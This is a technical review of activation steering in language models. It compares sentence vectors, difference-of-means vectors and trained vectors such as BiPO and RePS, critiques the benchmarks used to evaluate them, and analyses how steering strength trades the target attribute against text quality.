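The 2022 method has to search for a vector for each new sentence, which may take 500 rounds, while an autoencoder gets the vector from one pass through its encoder. For 1,000 test sentences, the search could take half a million rounds before any rewriting starts. The best value of λ also differs between sentences, so either a person or a sentiment classifier has to choose it each time, and the classifier would need its own labels.

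The choice of strength can also make a published result look better than it is. *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) uses the same arithmetic to test a newer kind of autoencoder, again with 100 sentences per sentiment. It tries strengths from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and reports only the best one.

### Word overlap on StylePTB

The 2022 study also tests steering on other kinds of rewriting. It uses *StylePTB* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which pairs short news sentences with versions that differ in one respect, such as tense, active or passive voice, or which adjective is emphasized. For 19 of the 21 StylePTB tasks, Subramani and colleagues averaged the steering vectors of 100 sentences from each class, took the difference between the two averages, and added it with λ = 0.25.

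They scored the outputs with BLEU-1, which ignores word order because it uses only the single-word share $p_1$, multiplied by the penalty $B$ for short outputs. Steering beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of the tasks for which both have scores. For adjective emphasis, steering scored 0.774, close to the 0.834 that people achieved.

That result is suspicious because the task is to emphasise one particular adjective, and a single vector computed from other sentences can't specify that adjective for GPT-2. The systems trained for the task receive the adjective as part of their input. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (2021), which describes the best of these systems, marks the adjective for the model and also lets it copy words from the source.

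Copying the source would explain the score. In one StylePTB pair, the source is "The comparable year-earlier number was 56 million a spokesman said" and the reference is "A spokesman said the year-earlier number of 56 million was comparable". All ten words of the source occur in the reference, which has eleven, so $p_1$ is 1 and $B$ is $e^{1-11/10}$, or 0.90. The unchanged sentence therefore scores 0.90 without emphasising anything. It shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so it would have done poorly on a score based on longer sequences.

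The same calculation works for the printed example of each task. The first column of scores is only a rough guide, because one pair may not match the average.

| Task | Unchanged source (one example) | Steering at λ = 0.25 | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an opening phrase to the end | 1.00 | 0.819 | 0.398 | – |
| Emphasise an adjective | 0.90 | 0.774 | 0.263 | 0.834 |
| Change to future tense | 0.80 | 0.699 | 0.895 | 0.954 |
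| Change active to passive | 0.78 | 0.666 | 0.476 | 0.931 |
| Remove a subordinate statement | 0.70 | 0.120 | 0.430 | 0.731 |
| Add information | 0.66 | 0.772 | 0.479 | 0.846 |
| Emphasise a verb | 0.60 | 0.548 | 0.309 | 0.649 |

The first row is the clearest case. Moving a phrase changes only the word order, so an unchanged sentence gets a perfect score, while steering gets 0.819. Subramani and colleagues describe phrase movement, adjective emphasis, added information and the passive as requiring minimal edits. These tasks do require few changes in vocabulary, but StylePTB ranks adjective emphasis and the passive among its hard tasks because source and reference differ at eight or nine word positions on average.

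The Yelp examples make near-copying more plausible, since seven of ten sentences were unchanged at twice this strength. This isn't conclusive, because the difference vectors for other tasks may be longer or shorter, so λ = 0.25 may not have an equally weak effect there. Copying also can't explain the score of 0.120 for removing a subordinate statement, which is far below what copies would get, so GPT-2 must often have written something else entirely. A score for the unchanged sources would show how much of the success is copying, but the published results don't include one.

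Subramani and colleagues say they chose BLEU-1 to follow earlier work. StylePTB reports BLEU for sequences of one to four words, along with three other measures. On the passive, its retrieval-based system scores 0.681 when only single words count and 0.427 when sequences of up to four words count. Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2023) later compared their own system with steering in *Fine-grained Text Style Transfer with Diffusion-Based Language Models*, but they could report only single-word scores for steering. Their system, which was trained on the sentence pairs, scored 0.985 on the change to future tense, compared with 0.699 for steering.

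### A larger model

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) tried sentence vectors on Alpaca-7B, a model about sixty times the size of the smallest GPT-2. They wanted to influence its answers to questions, so they skipped the step of finding a vector for the text being changed. They averaged the sentence vectors for each sentiment and added the difference between the averages to the model's activations as it answered.

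They limited the search to sentences of at most 50 characters and to three layers, but it still took 150 hours on one high-end graphics processor to find 470 usable vectors per layer for Yelp. They compared these vectors with the activations the model produces when it processes a sentence. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours for the entire data set of 542,000 sentences.

On 49 prompts that invited an opinion, differences between recorded activations moved the sentiment of the answers further than differences between sentence vectors did. Steering toward positive sentiment again worked better than steering toward negative. Strong steering sometimes made the model repeat itself, especially with the sentence vectors. In one case, text steered with a vector for sadness described an elderly woman as "sadly sadly sadly". Konen and colleagues concluded that recorded activations performed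 better and took less compute.

Their experiment concerns newly written answers, so it doesn't show that recorded activations could be used to rewrite a given sentence. The sentence vector is still useful for that task because it carries the content that the rewrite should keep.

### The claims of 2026

In his 2026 retrospective, Subramani writes that a single direction "can flip sentiment reliably" on the Yelp data, but he gives no new measurements. The supporting table reprints two of the original examples. For "the taste is excellent!", it stops at λ = 1.5, with the repetitive output about bitter taste.

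The original evidence shows that vector arithmetic can change a sentence's sentiment, sometimes perfectly, but not that it does so reliably. By a strict reading, four of the ten published examples reverse the sentiment at λ = 2 and keep the subject without dropping other content: the desserts, the fries, the taste and the sentence that began with "gross". Ten chosen examples can't establish a success rate, but the matched systems were not reliable either.

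The retrospective also describes the method differently. Subramani now calls it difference-of-means steering and gives the added vector as $\lambda(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}})$, without the sentence's own vector. The 2022 experiment always included the sentence's vector, and without it GPT-2 would have had no particular sentence to rewrite. The shorter formula fits later work, in which researchers add an attribute vector to whatever the model is writing, something the 2022 Yelp test did not try. The two accounts also differ on where the vector is added, which is after self-attention in the original and after the feed-forward block in the retrospective.

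Subramani's further claim that this was the first demonstration of concept steering at inference time, meaning while a trained model is in use, is wrong if read broadly. In 2019, PPLM had already steered a frozen GPT-2 toward sentiments and topics, and Shen, Mueller and colleagues had subtracted averages of 100 Yelp sentences, an idea they took from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

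It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the 2022 experiment was the first of these to use one stored difference of averages inside an ordinary language model that nobody had trained for the purpose. PPLM computed a new change for every token, and the autoencoders needed a network trained to turn vectors into sentences.

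## Vectors for a whole attribute, computed or trained

A rewrite needs a vector for the given sentence, but a developer who wants a model's own answers to be more positive needs only one attribute vector $v$ that works with any prompt. Researchers get such a vector in three ways. They can subtract averages of sentence vectors, $\bar{z}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{z}_{\text{neg}}$, as Subramani and colleagues did for the Yelp rewrites. They can instead let the model read the examples, record its activations $a$ at some layer, and take the difference of means:

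$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}$$

Or they can train $v$ itself by gradient descent, on a loss $L$ that is low when the steered model shows the attribute across a set $D$ of examples:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{x \in D} L(x, v)$$

Direct training takes one search for the whole set, instead of one for each example.

### One pair of prompts

Recorded activations can work with as little as one example on each side. In Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, a developer picks two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and proceeds as follows:

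1. Pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one set from the other, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a steering strength, usually below 15, and add it to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token.

None of these steps needs a gradient, so any machine that can run the model can compute the vector. Finding a good pair takes trial and error, though. Turner and colleagues tried several pairs for their demonstrations and list vectors that failed. The two texts in a pair also differ in more than the intended attribute. The vector from "Love" and "Hate" turned an insult into a declaration of love, which is positive but also romantic.

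The method works well for topics. A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank raised the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Adding the vector at layer 6 of 48 worked best.

For sentiment, the latest version of the paper uses IMDb film reviews instead of Yelp sentences. The model should continue a review with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier determines whether it does. The table gives the share of successful switches and the perplexity of the text.

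| System | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| OPT, Activation Addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, Activation Addition | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| PREADD (a decoding method) on OPT | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |

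Turner and colleagues claim the best result for turning negative reviews positive, but they got it with LLaMA-3, a newer model than the others in the table. On OPT, PREADD did better than Activation Addition, 62.4% to 56.4%. For turning positive reviews negative, they write that the only method ahead of theirs produces much less fluent text. But FUDGE also beat Activation Addition on OPT, 53.2% to 43.2%, at nearly the same perplexity.

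The unsteered models already turned more than 40% of negative reviews positive, so the gains from steering are smaller than the success rates suggest. On OPT, steering raised the success rate by 12 percentage points toward positive sentiment and 26 toward negative. On LLaMA-3, the gains were 25 and 13 points. Perplexities are hard to compare across methods because Turner and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.3, while the published figures for the competing methods used a top-p of 1. A lower top-p restricts sampling to likelier words, which usually lowers perplexity.

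### Averages over many examples

A vector from one pair carries every accident of those two prompts, and averaging over more pairs reduces this noise. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of steering methods, describes Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) as this extension of Activation Addition. CAA uses hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question $q$, but one ends with the answer letter $c^+$ that shows the wanted behaviour and the other with the opposite letter $c^-$. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter:

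$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[ a(q, c^+) - a(q, c^-) \right]$$

The question is the same on both sides, so its topic largely cancels.

Yelp sentences have no such partners, so when Konen and colleagues compared recorded activations with sentence vectors on Alpaca-7B, they averaged each over the positive and negative sentences separately. For attributes with more than two classes, they subtracted the average of all the other classes from each class's average. This takes six vectors for six emotions, instead of one for each of the thirty possible changes from one emotion to another.

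They searched for sentence vectors in layers 18 to 20 and counted a vector as usable if its loss fell below 5, since vectors with a higher loss tended to produce ungrammatical text. This limit is loose, so some of the 470 vectors per layer may not reproduce their sentence exactly.

Before steering with either kind of vector, Konen and colleagues tested how clearly each kind encodes sentiment. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive sentences from negative ones by their vectors. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on recorded activations scored at least 0.97 from the third layer onward and almost 1 in layers 18 to 20. Probes on sentence vectors scored lower on Yelp. On a test of Shakespearean against modern English, they scored at most 0.80,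 compared with 0.96 for activations.

For emotions, the order reversed: on the 89 comments for which the search had found a sentence vector, sentence vectors scored 0.82 in layer 19 and activations scored 0.74. Activations reached 0.90 once the probe could use the rest of the data. Konen and colleagues warn that the reversal may be a statistical accident. If it is real, part of the advantage of recording activations comes from using far more examples, which is practical because recording takes little compute. Their steering tests on emotions also suggest this, because vectors averaged from only those 89 activations steered opinion prompts poorly.

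For the sentiment test, they wrote 50 factual prompts, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 subjective ones, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" VADER, a rule-based program, scored the sentiment of the answers. Steering had almost no effect on factual answers, which leave little room for sentiment, so the advantage of recorded activations over sentence vectors comes from the subjective prompts. The split is imperfect, since "How do caterpillars turn into butterflies?" is listed as subjective.

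One test used a prompt for a vacation anecdote and the recorded Yelp vector at a strength of 1. The positive answer described a relaxing family trip to the beach, and the negative answer described racist abuse and a physical attack. Steering changed the events as well as the tone, which is acceptable when generating new text but not when rewriting existing text.

For comparison, Konen and colleagues added "Write the answer in a positive manner" to the prompt instead of steering. On average this barely changed the sentiment, although replacing "positive" with the name of an emotion had a much larger effect. This is weak evidence against prompting because they tested only one wording on one early instruction-tuned model.

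The automatic scores also need careful interpretation. In one example, a steered review of headphones ended up as the word "great" repeated, which a word-based program would rate as very positive. The example is labeled as steering toward negative sentiment, but the label is evidently wrong because the texts become more positive as the steering strength rises.

### How food gets into a sentiment vector

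When Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca about a typical family's day in 1980 and steered it toward positive sentiment, it described a day of "great food", with a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner. They attribute the focus on food to the restaurant reviews they used to make the vector.

It is not obvious why this happens, because both groups of Yelp sentences come from the same kind of review, and a difference of means should remove whatever the groups share. Suppose each activation is the sum of a sentiment part, $u_{+}$ or $u_{-}$, and a topic part. If topic $k$ contributes $m_k$ and makes up a share $p_k^{+}$ of the positive sentences and $p_k^{-}$ of the negative ones, then

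$$v = (u_{+} - u_{-}) + \sum_k (p_k^{+} - p_k^{-})\, m_k$$

A topic drops out only if it is equally common on both sides.

Suppose each sentence is represented by two numbers. The first is 1 for praise and −1 for complaints, and the second is 1 for sentences about food and 0 for all others. If 70% of the positive sentences and 50% of the negative ones are about food, the averages are (1, 0.7) and (−1, 0.5), and their difference is (2, 0.2). Steering with this difference at a strength of 1.2, which Konen and colleagues used for the question about 1980, adds 0.24 to the food number of every text. Nobody would notice this in a restaurant review, but it makes an answer about family life more likely to mention meals. If 70% of both the positive and the negative sentences were about food, the second number of the difference would be zero.

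Equal shares of food reviews don't remove all the bias, because people praise and criticize restaurants in words specific to food. A third number could represent taste, with 1 for "delicious", −1 for "bland" and 0 for anything unrelated to food. With 70% food on both sides, this number averages 0.7 for positive reviews and −0.7 for negative ones, a difference of 1.4. The vector therefore still pushes an answer about family life toward delicious meals. This bias comes from the mismatch between the reviews that supplied the vector and the text that the model is writing. Konen and colleagues didn't measure how much this mismatch and unequal shares each contribute.

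Better matching helps when positive and negative reviews differ in topic. For each positive activation, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) finds the most similar negative activation in the same batch and subtracts it. An activation from praise for a soup would probably be paired with one from a complaint about food, so the topic would cancel. The taste component would remain, because praise for a soup and a complaint about a soup differ in taste.

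*SENSESHIFT* (2026) also warns that steering depends on the quality of the contrasting examples. It builds its sentiment vector from sentences with a sentiment score above 0.9 in either direction. On Yelp, this filter would remove neutral sentences that are labelled positive or negative only because their review was, but the remaining sentences would still be about food. A more direct remedy is to take the examples from the same kind of text that the model will write.

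### Which activations to record

Recording activations also requires choosing a token position. CAA uses the answer letter, while other methods use the last token of a prompt or average over a whole text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models were steered toward 20 targets, including happy and angry answers, heavy use of emoji, mentions of coffee, and refusals. An answer counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the target and was still readable. The table gives average success rates.

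| Text that the model read | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The method closest to Konen and colleagues', averaging activations over finished answers, worked worst, even though those answers plainly show the behaviour. Activations from the last token before the answer worked best. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the activation just before an answer has to set up the behaviour, whereas later activations may only reflect that the behaviour is already in the text.

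They tested this on 16 tasks in which the model completes a relation, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has no answer left to prepare. Activations from before the answer steered far better than an average that also included activations from the answer.

Style is less clear-cut, because halfway through an angry answer the model has already written angry words and is about to write more. An average over the text therefore contains some of the useful signal. To check this, Ye and colleagues computed a direction from activations just before the target behaviour and removed it from the vectors based on instruction, question and answer. Success on Gemma fell from 52.1% to 30.5%, with smaller drops on the other two models. The presence of this signal would explain why averages over example texts work at all.

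Ye and colleagues also propose a cleaner contrast, called tail subtraction. They run the model on an instruction, examples, a question and the first words of an answer, then run it again on only the question and those first words, and take the difference between the two final activations. The local topic is the same in both runs, so it should mostly cancel. For averaged vectors, switching from an ordinary contrast to tail subtraction raised success from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma, from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama, and from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen.

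These are best-case figures, because Ye and colleagues report the best layer and strength for each condition. Activations from before the answer still worked better when the settings were chosen on separate questions. However, an earlier study of persona traits, which they mention, reached a different conclusion. They did not test plain positive and negative sentiment or models without instruction tuning.

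Other researchers have also found that the token position matters. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's attention to choose a token separately in each block. It could steer 78.2% of 512 concepts, compared with 49.3% when the researchers always used the same formatting token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that chat models place different numbers of formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply. This can change the best position, so a position that works for one model needs to be checked on another.

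### Training on labelled text

Recording activations never checks whether adding the vector has the wanted effect. Training does, because its loss depends on what the steered model predicts. The simplest loss extends the search for a sentence vector from one sentence to a whole collection. If $p_{v}(x)$ is the probability of a text $x$ under the steered model, a sentiment vector could minimise

$$L(v) = -\sum_{x \in \text{pos}} \log p_{v}(x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in \text{neg}} \log p_{-v}(x)$$

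Adding the vector should make positive texts more likely, and subtracting it should make negative texts more likely.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, used this objective for LM-Steer, but trained a matrix instead of a vector. A language model computes the logit of a word as the product of its last activation $c$ and the word's output embedding $e$. LM-Steer replaces each embedding with

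$$e' = (I + \varepsilon W)\, e$$

where $I$ leaves the embedding as it is, $W$ is the trained matrix, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength and direction. Since $c^{\top}(I + \varepsilon W)e = (c + \varepsilon W^{\top} c)^{\top} e$, this is the same as adding the vector $\varepsilon W^{\top} c$ to the last activation. That vector depends on $c$, so it can differ between "the desserts were" and "the waiter was". LM-Steer is therefore not a single steering vector in the strict sense. For GPT-2 Large, with 1,280 numbers per activation, $W$ has about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2% of the model's size. One vector would have 1,280.

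Han and colleagues also tested a fixed bonus for each word, which is all that a fixed vector can provide at the output. Their results therefore show what the dependence on context adds. They trained on film reviews and used a classifier to measure the share of positive continuations. The prompts were neutral or had the sentiment opposite to the target.

| System (GPT-2 Large) | Toward positive: neutral prompts | Toward positive: negative prompts | Toward negative: neutral prompts | Toward negative: positive prompts |
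|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 99.1% |
| Fixed bonus per word | 86.4% | 25.6% | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| LM-Steer | 90.7% | 41.2% | 8.0% | 54.8% |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 3.8% | 36.0% |

LM-Steer beat the fixed bonus in all four columns, with the largest gains on prompts whose sentiment was opposite to the target. Its perplexity was also much lower when steering toward positive sentiment, at 41 against 99. DExperts was clearly better at steering toward negative sentiment.

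Han and colleagues' training setup might also address the food problem. They trained a second matrix, $W_{\text{dummy}}$, along with $W$, using $W + W_{\text{dummy}}$ for positive texts and $-W + W_{\text{dummy}}$ for negative ones. $W_{\text{dummy}}$ could then capture anything common to all the reviews, leaving $W$ with the contrast between positive and negative. Like a balanced difference of means, this would not remove a kind of praise that only occurs in reviews.

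### Training on preferences

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that the activations in CAA may not represent the behaviour at all. In one of the multiple-choice questions, the user has found gold and asks whether to keep it secretly or tell the authorities. The researchers appended the letter for keeping it and added the CAA vector for seeking wealth, but Llama-2 still advised against taking the gold, so an activation recorded at that letter evidently doesn't represent a desire for wealth.

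Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), trains a vector on pairs of complete answers. Each question $q$ has an answer $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and an answer $r_O$ that shows the opposite. If $p$ is the original model's probability and $p_{dv}$ the probability after adding $dv$, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( d\beta \left[ \log \frac{p_{dv}(r_T \mid q)}{p(r_T \mid q)} - \log \frac{p_{dv}(r_O \mid q)}{p(r_O \mid q)} \right] \right)$$

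Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, $\beta$ controls how far the steered model moves from the original, and $d$ is randomly 1 or −1. With $d = 1$, the loss falls when adding the vector raises the target answer's probability relative to the opposite answer's. With $d = -1$, it falls when subtracting the vector lowers that relative probability. For example, if adding the vector doubles the probability of $r_T$ and halves that of $r_O$, the bracket is $2 \log 2$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is then 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a zero vector.

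Cao and colleagues tested personas but not sentiment. GPT-4 rated how strongly Llama 2's answers showed each persona, from 1 to 4. The power-seeking vector raised the average rating from 1.67 to 2.38 when added and lowered it to 1.20 when subtracted. The wealth-seeking vector raised the average from 1.46 to 1.89 when added and lowered it to 1.25 when subtracted. BiPO covered a wider range than CAA on all four personas. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within half a percentage point of the unsteered model's 45.9%. The vectors also worked on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so a vector can sometimes work on a closely related model.

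Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that BiPO's comparison with the original model holds the vector back. A steered answer is often one that the original model would hardly ever give, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the ratios. For a question $x$, an ordinary answer $y$ and an answer $y^c$ with the wanted concept, it uses

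$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|} \log p_{v}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|} \log p_{v}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ keeps long answers from dominating. The weight $\beta^{+}$ is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns $y^c$ a lower probability than $y$. A matching term, $\Delta^{-}$, rewards the ordinary answer after RePS removes any positive component along $v$ from the activations. The total loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log \sigma(\Delta^{-})$. Wu and colleagues also vary the steering strength during training, so the vector isn't fitted to a single strength.

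Their test set, AxBench, covers hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", with 72 training pairs for each. A language model rates how well an answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. These are the results for single vectors on two sizes of Gemma-2:

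| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Likelihood of the steered answers | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

Most of the improvement over a difference of means comes from training on likelihood, and RePS adds a smaller amount. On the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, RePS scored 1.230 and likelihood training scored 1.219. On the 27-billion-parameter version, RePS scored 1.269 and likelihood training scored 1.228.

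BiPO may have done poorly partly because Cao and colleagues designed it for pairs of opposite answers, whereas the pairs here contrast a concept with its absence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers trained BiPO vectors on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, using opposite answers that seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and found middle layers most effective.

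Wu and colleagues did not test sentiment either, and AxBench may overstate how much training helps with sentiment. Many AxBench concepts require the model to bring in an unrelated subject, whereas a sentiment vector only has to favour one of two attitudes that the model routinely expresses. The difference-of-means scores also come from an earlier study, whose vectors did not get the extensive tuning that Wu and colleagues gave their trained ones.

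### A strength for each text

All of these vectors still need a strength, and the Yelp rewrites showed that the right value differs from one sentence to the next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate it for each input. Their 2025 method, GCAV, starts with a probe like those of Konen and colleagues. It estimates the probability that an activation $e$ belongs to the wanted attribute as

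$$P(e) = \sigma(w^{\top} e + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts. The steering vector is $w$ scaled to length 1, which is the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. GCAV then adds just enough of it to reach a chosen probability $p_0$:

$$\lambda = \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} - b - w^{\top} e}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If $P(e)$ is already at least $p_0$, it adds nothing. For a target of 90%, the first term is 2.2. If $w$ has length 2, a text with a probe score $w^{\top} e + b$ of −1 (a 27% probability of being positive) needs a strength of 1.6. A text with a score of 1 needs 0.6, and one with a score of 3 needs none because it is already past the target.

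Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the model continue 1,000 negative film reviews, each cut off after 32 tokens, in a positive tone. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, GCAV succeeded on 55.7% and Activation Addition on 42.4%. On the version without chat training, the two were much closer, at 48.3% and 45.5%. A decoding method reached 49.6% on that version, but with far worse perplexity.

Part of GCAV's success came from filtering its training prompts. The 55.7% comes from a version that keeps only the prompts to which the model responded as intended. Without this filter, success on the chat model was 50.1%. That fits Cao and colleagues' complaint that a model may not show the behaviour a prompt asks for.

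The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the steering strength, because GCAV and Activation Addition also use different directions and different amounts of data. A test on toxicity gives only slight support for varying the strength. More toxic prompts should need stronger steering away from toxicity, but the correlation between prompt toxicity and steering strength was 0.23 without the filter and 0.15 with it.

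Several other methods also adapt the strength. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes CAST, which only decides whether to steer, and MERA, which, like GCAV, sets the strength by the distance from a probe's boundary. But a probe can be wrong about texts unlike its training examples. A sentiment probe trained on restaurant reviews might give a chemistry question a low score, which would make the steering strong. To guard against this, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) separately compares the prompt's activation with the contrasting examples and weakens the steering, or turns it off, when the examples offer little support.

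## Steering strength and the loss of text quality

As the steering strength λ increased, the sentiment of the rewritten Yelp sentences tended to shift abruptly rather than gradually, partly because of greedy decoding. In later experiments with longer texts, the attribute usually strengthens more gradually, though in uneven steps, and the text starts to deteriorate once λ is high enough.

### What a value of λ means

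A value of λ means little by itself. It multiplies a vector $v$, so the push has length $\lambda\lVert v \rVert$, and its effect depends on the length of the activation $h$ that receives it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength:

$$\eta = \frac{|\lambda|\, \lVert v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives figures for a model that handles images and text. At the three layers it steers, activations have average lengths of about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. With λ = 1, the push is about a seventh as long as the activation. A developer who defined a strength of 1 as one full activation length would push about seven times as hard with the same number.

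*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that activation lengths vary with depth and between model families, so a fixed λ can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Activation lengths also grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

Normalising the steering vector (dividing it by its own length) makes λ the length of the change to the activation. This makes λ comparable across vectors at the same layer, but a change of length 5 is small for an activation of length 300 and large for one of length 20. Setting the change as a fraction of the activation's length corrects for this. Normalising also discards information, because the length of a difference-of-means vector is the distance between the means of the positive and negative examples.

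Even at the same relative strength, steering has different effects at different depths. Raj steered four models at seven depths, with η = 0.20, and measured how steering one behaviour changed the probability of others. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths.

The number of steered layers also matters, since the vectors added at successive layers accumulate. A λ of 0.15 at each of 32 layers could amount to 4.8 times the vector, if every layer used the same vector and no layer altered what earlier ones had added. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used strengths of 5, 10 and 50, but with vectors of length 1 and only at the last layer. Strengths such as 0.15 and 50 therefore can't be compared without knowing the length of the vectors and which layers were steered.

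### Why equal steps have unequal effects

Even if a word's logit rises linearly with λ, the softmax keeps its probability from doing the same. In the dessert example, "bland" has a logit of 2 and "tasty" a logit of 1. If each unit of λ adds 1 to the logit of "tasty", its probability rises from 27% to 50%, 73%, 88% and then 95%. The first two steps add 23 percentage points each, while the fourth adds only 7.

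Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the general case for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly and is steered by a difference of means. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. In this model, steering changes the probability of $z$ after a context $c$ to

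$$p_\lambda(z \mid c) \propto p(z \mid c)\, e^{\lambda M(z)}$$

As λ increases, the tokens with the highest $M$ eventually take nearly all the probability, even from other positive words. Suppose "delicious" starts with a logit of −1 but gains 2 for each unit of λ. The probability of "tasty" is 26% without steering, 42% at λ = 1 and λ = 2, 26% at λ = 3, and 12% at λ = 4, where "delicious" has 88%. The total probability of positive words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, but fewer of them remain likely.

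The model's average loss on ordinary text follows a different curve. For small λ it rises by about

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \text{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of context $j$ in the data and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that can follow it. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The attribute, by contrast, grows roughly in proportion to λ at first, which leaves a range of small strengths where steering gains more than it costs.

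At very large strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. A transformer rescales its activations before computing the logits, so once $\lambda v$ is much larger than the original activations, only the direction of $v$ matters. The model then gives the highest probabilities to nearly the same words at every position, which would explain outputs that repeat a word such as "great".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, depression and optimism. Another model judged whether sampled texts showed the concept. The concept's presence mostly followed an S-curve as steering strength increased, with exceptions where punctuation became the most probable token and the text broke down. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted.

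### People rate steered emotions

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked people to rate text generated at different values of λ. They computed difference-of-means vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer of a modified Llama 3 8B. The model answered 19 prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents", at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They left out higher strengths because the text often became incoherent in preliminary tests. Each of 190 participants read all the answers to one prompt and rated six emotions and comprehensibility from 0 to 7, giving more than 7,000 ratings. The study tested emotions, so its results apply only indirectly to Yelp sentiment.

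The table gives average ratings for three of the emotions. "Clarity" stands for comprehensibility.

| λ | Disgust | Clarity | Fear | Clarity | Anger | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 | 0.91 | 5.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 1.35 | 5.78 | 1.11 | 5.90 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 | 1.97 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 | 1.63 | 5.66 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 | 2.34 | 5.58 |
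| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 | 2.95 | 5.16 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 | 3.36 | 5.00 |
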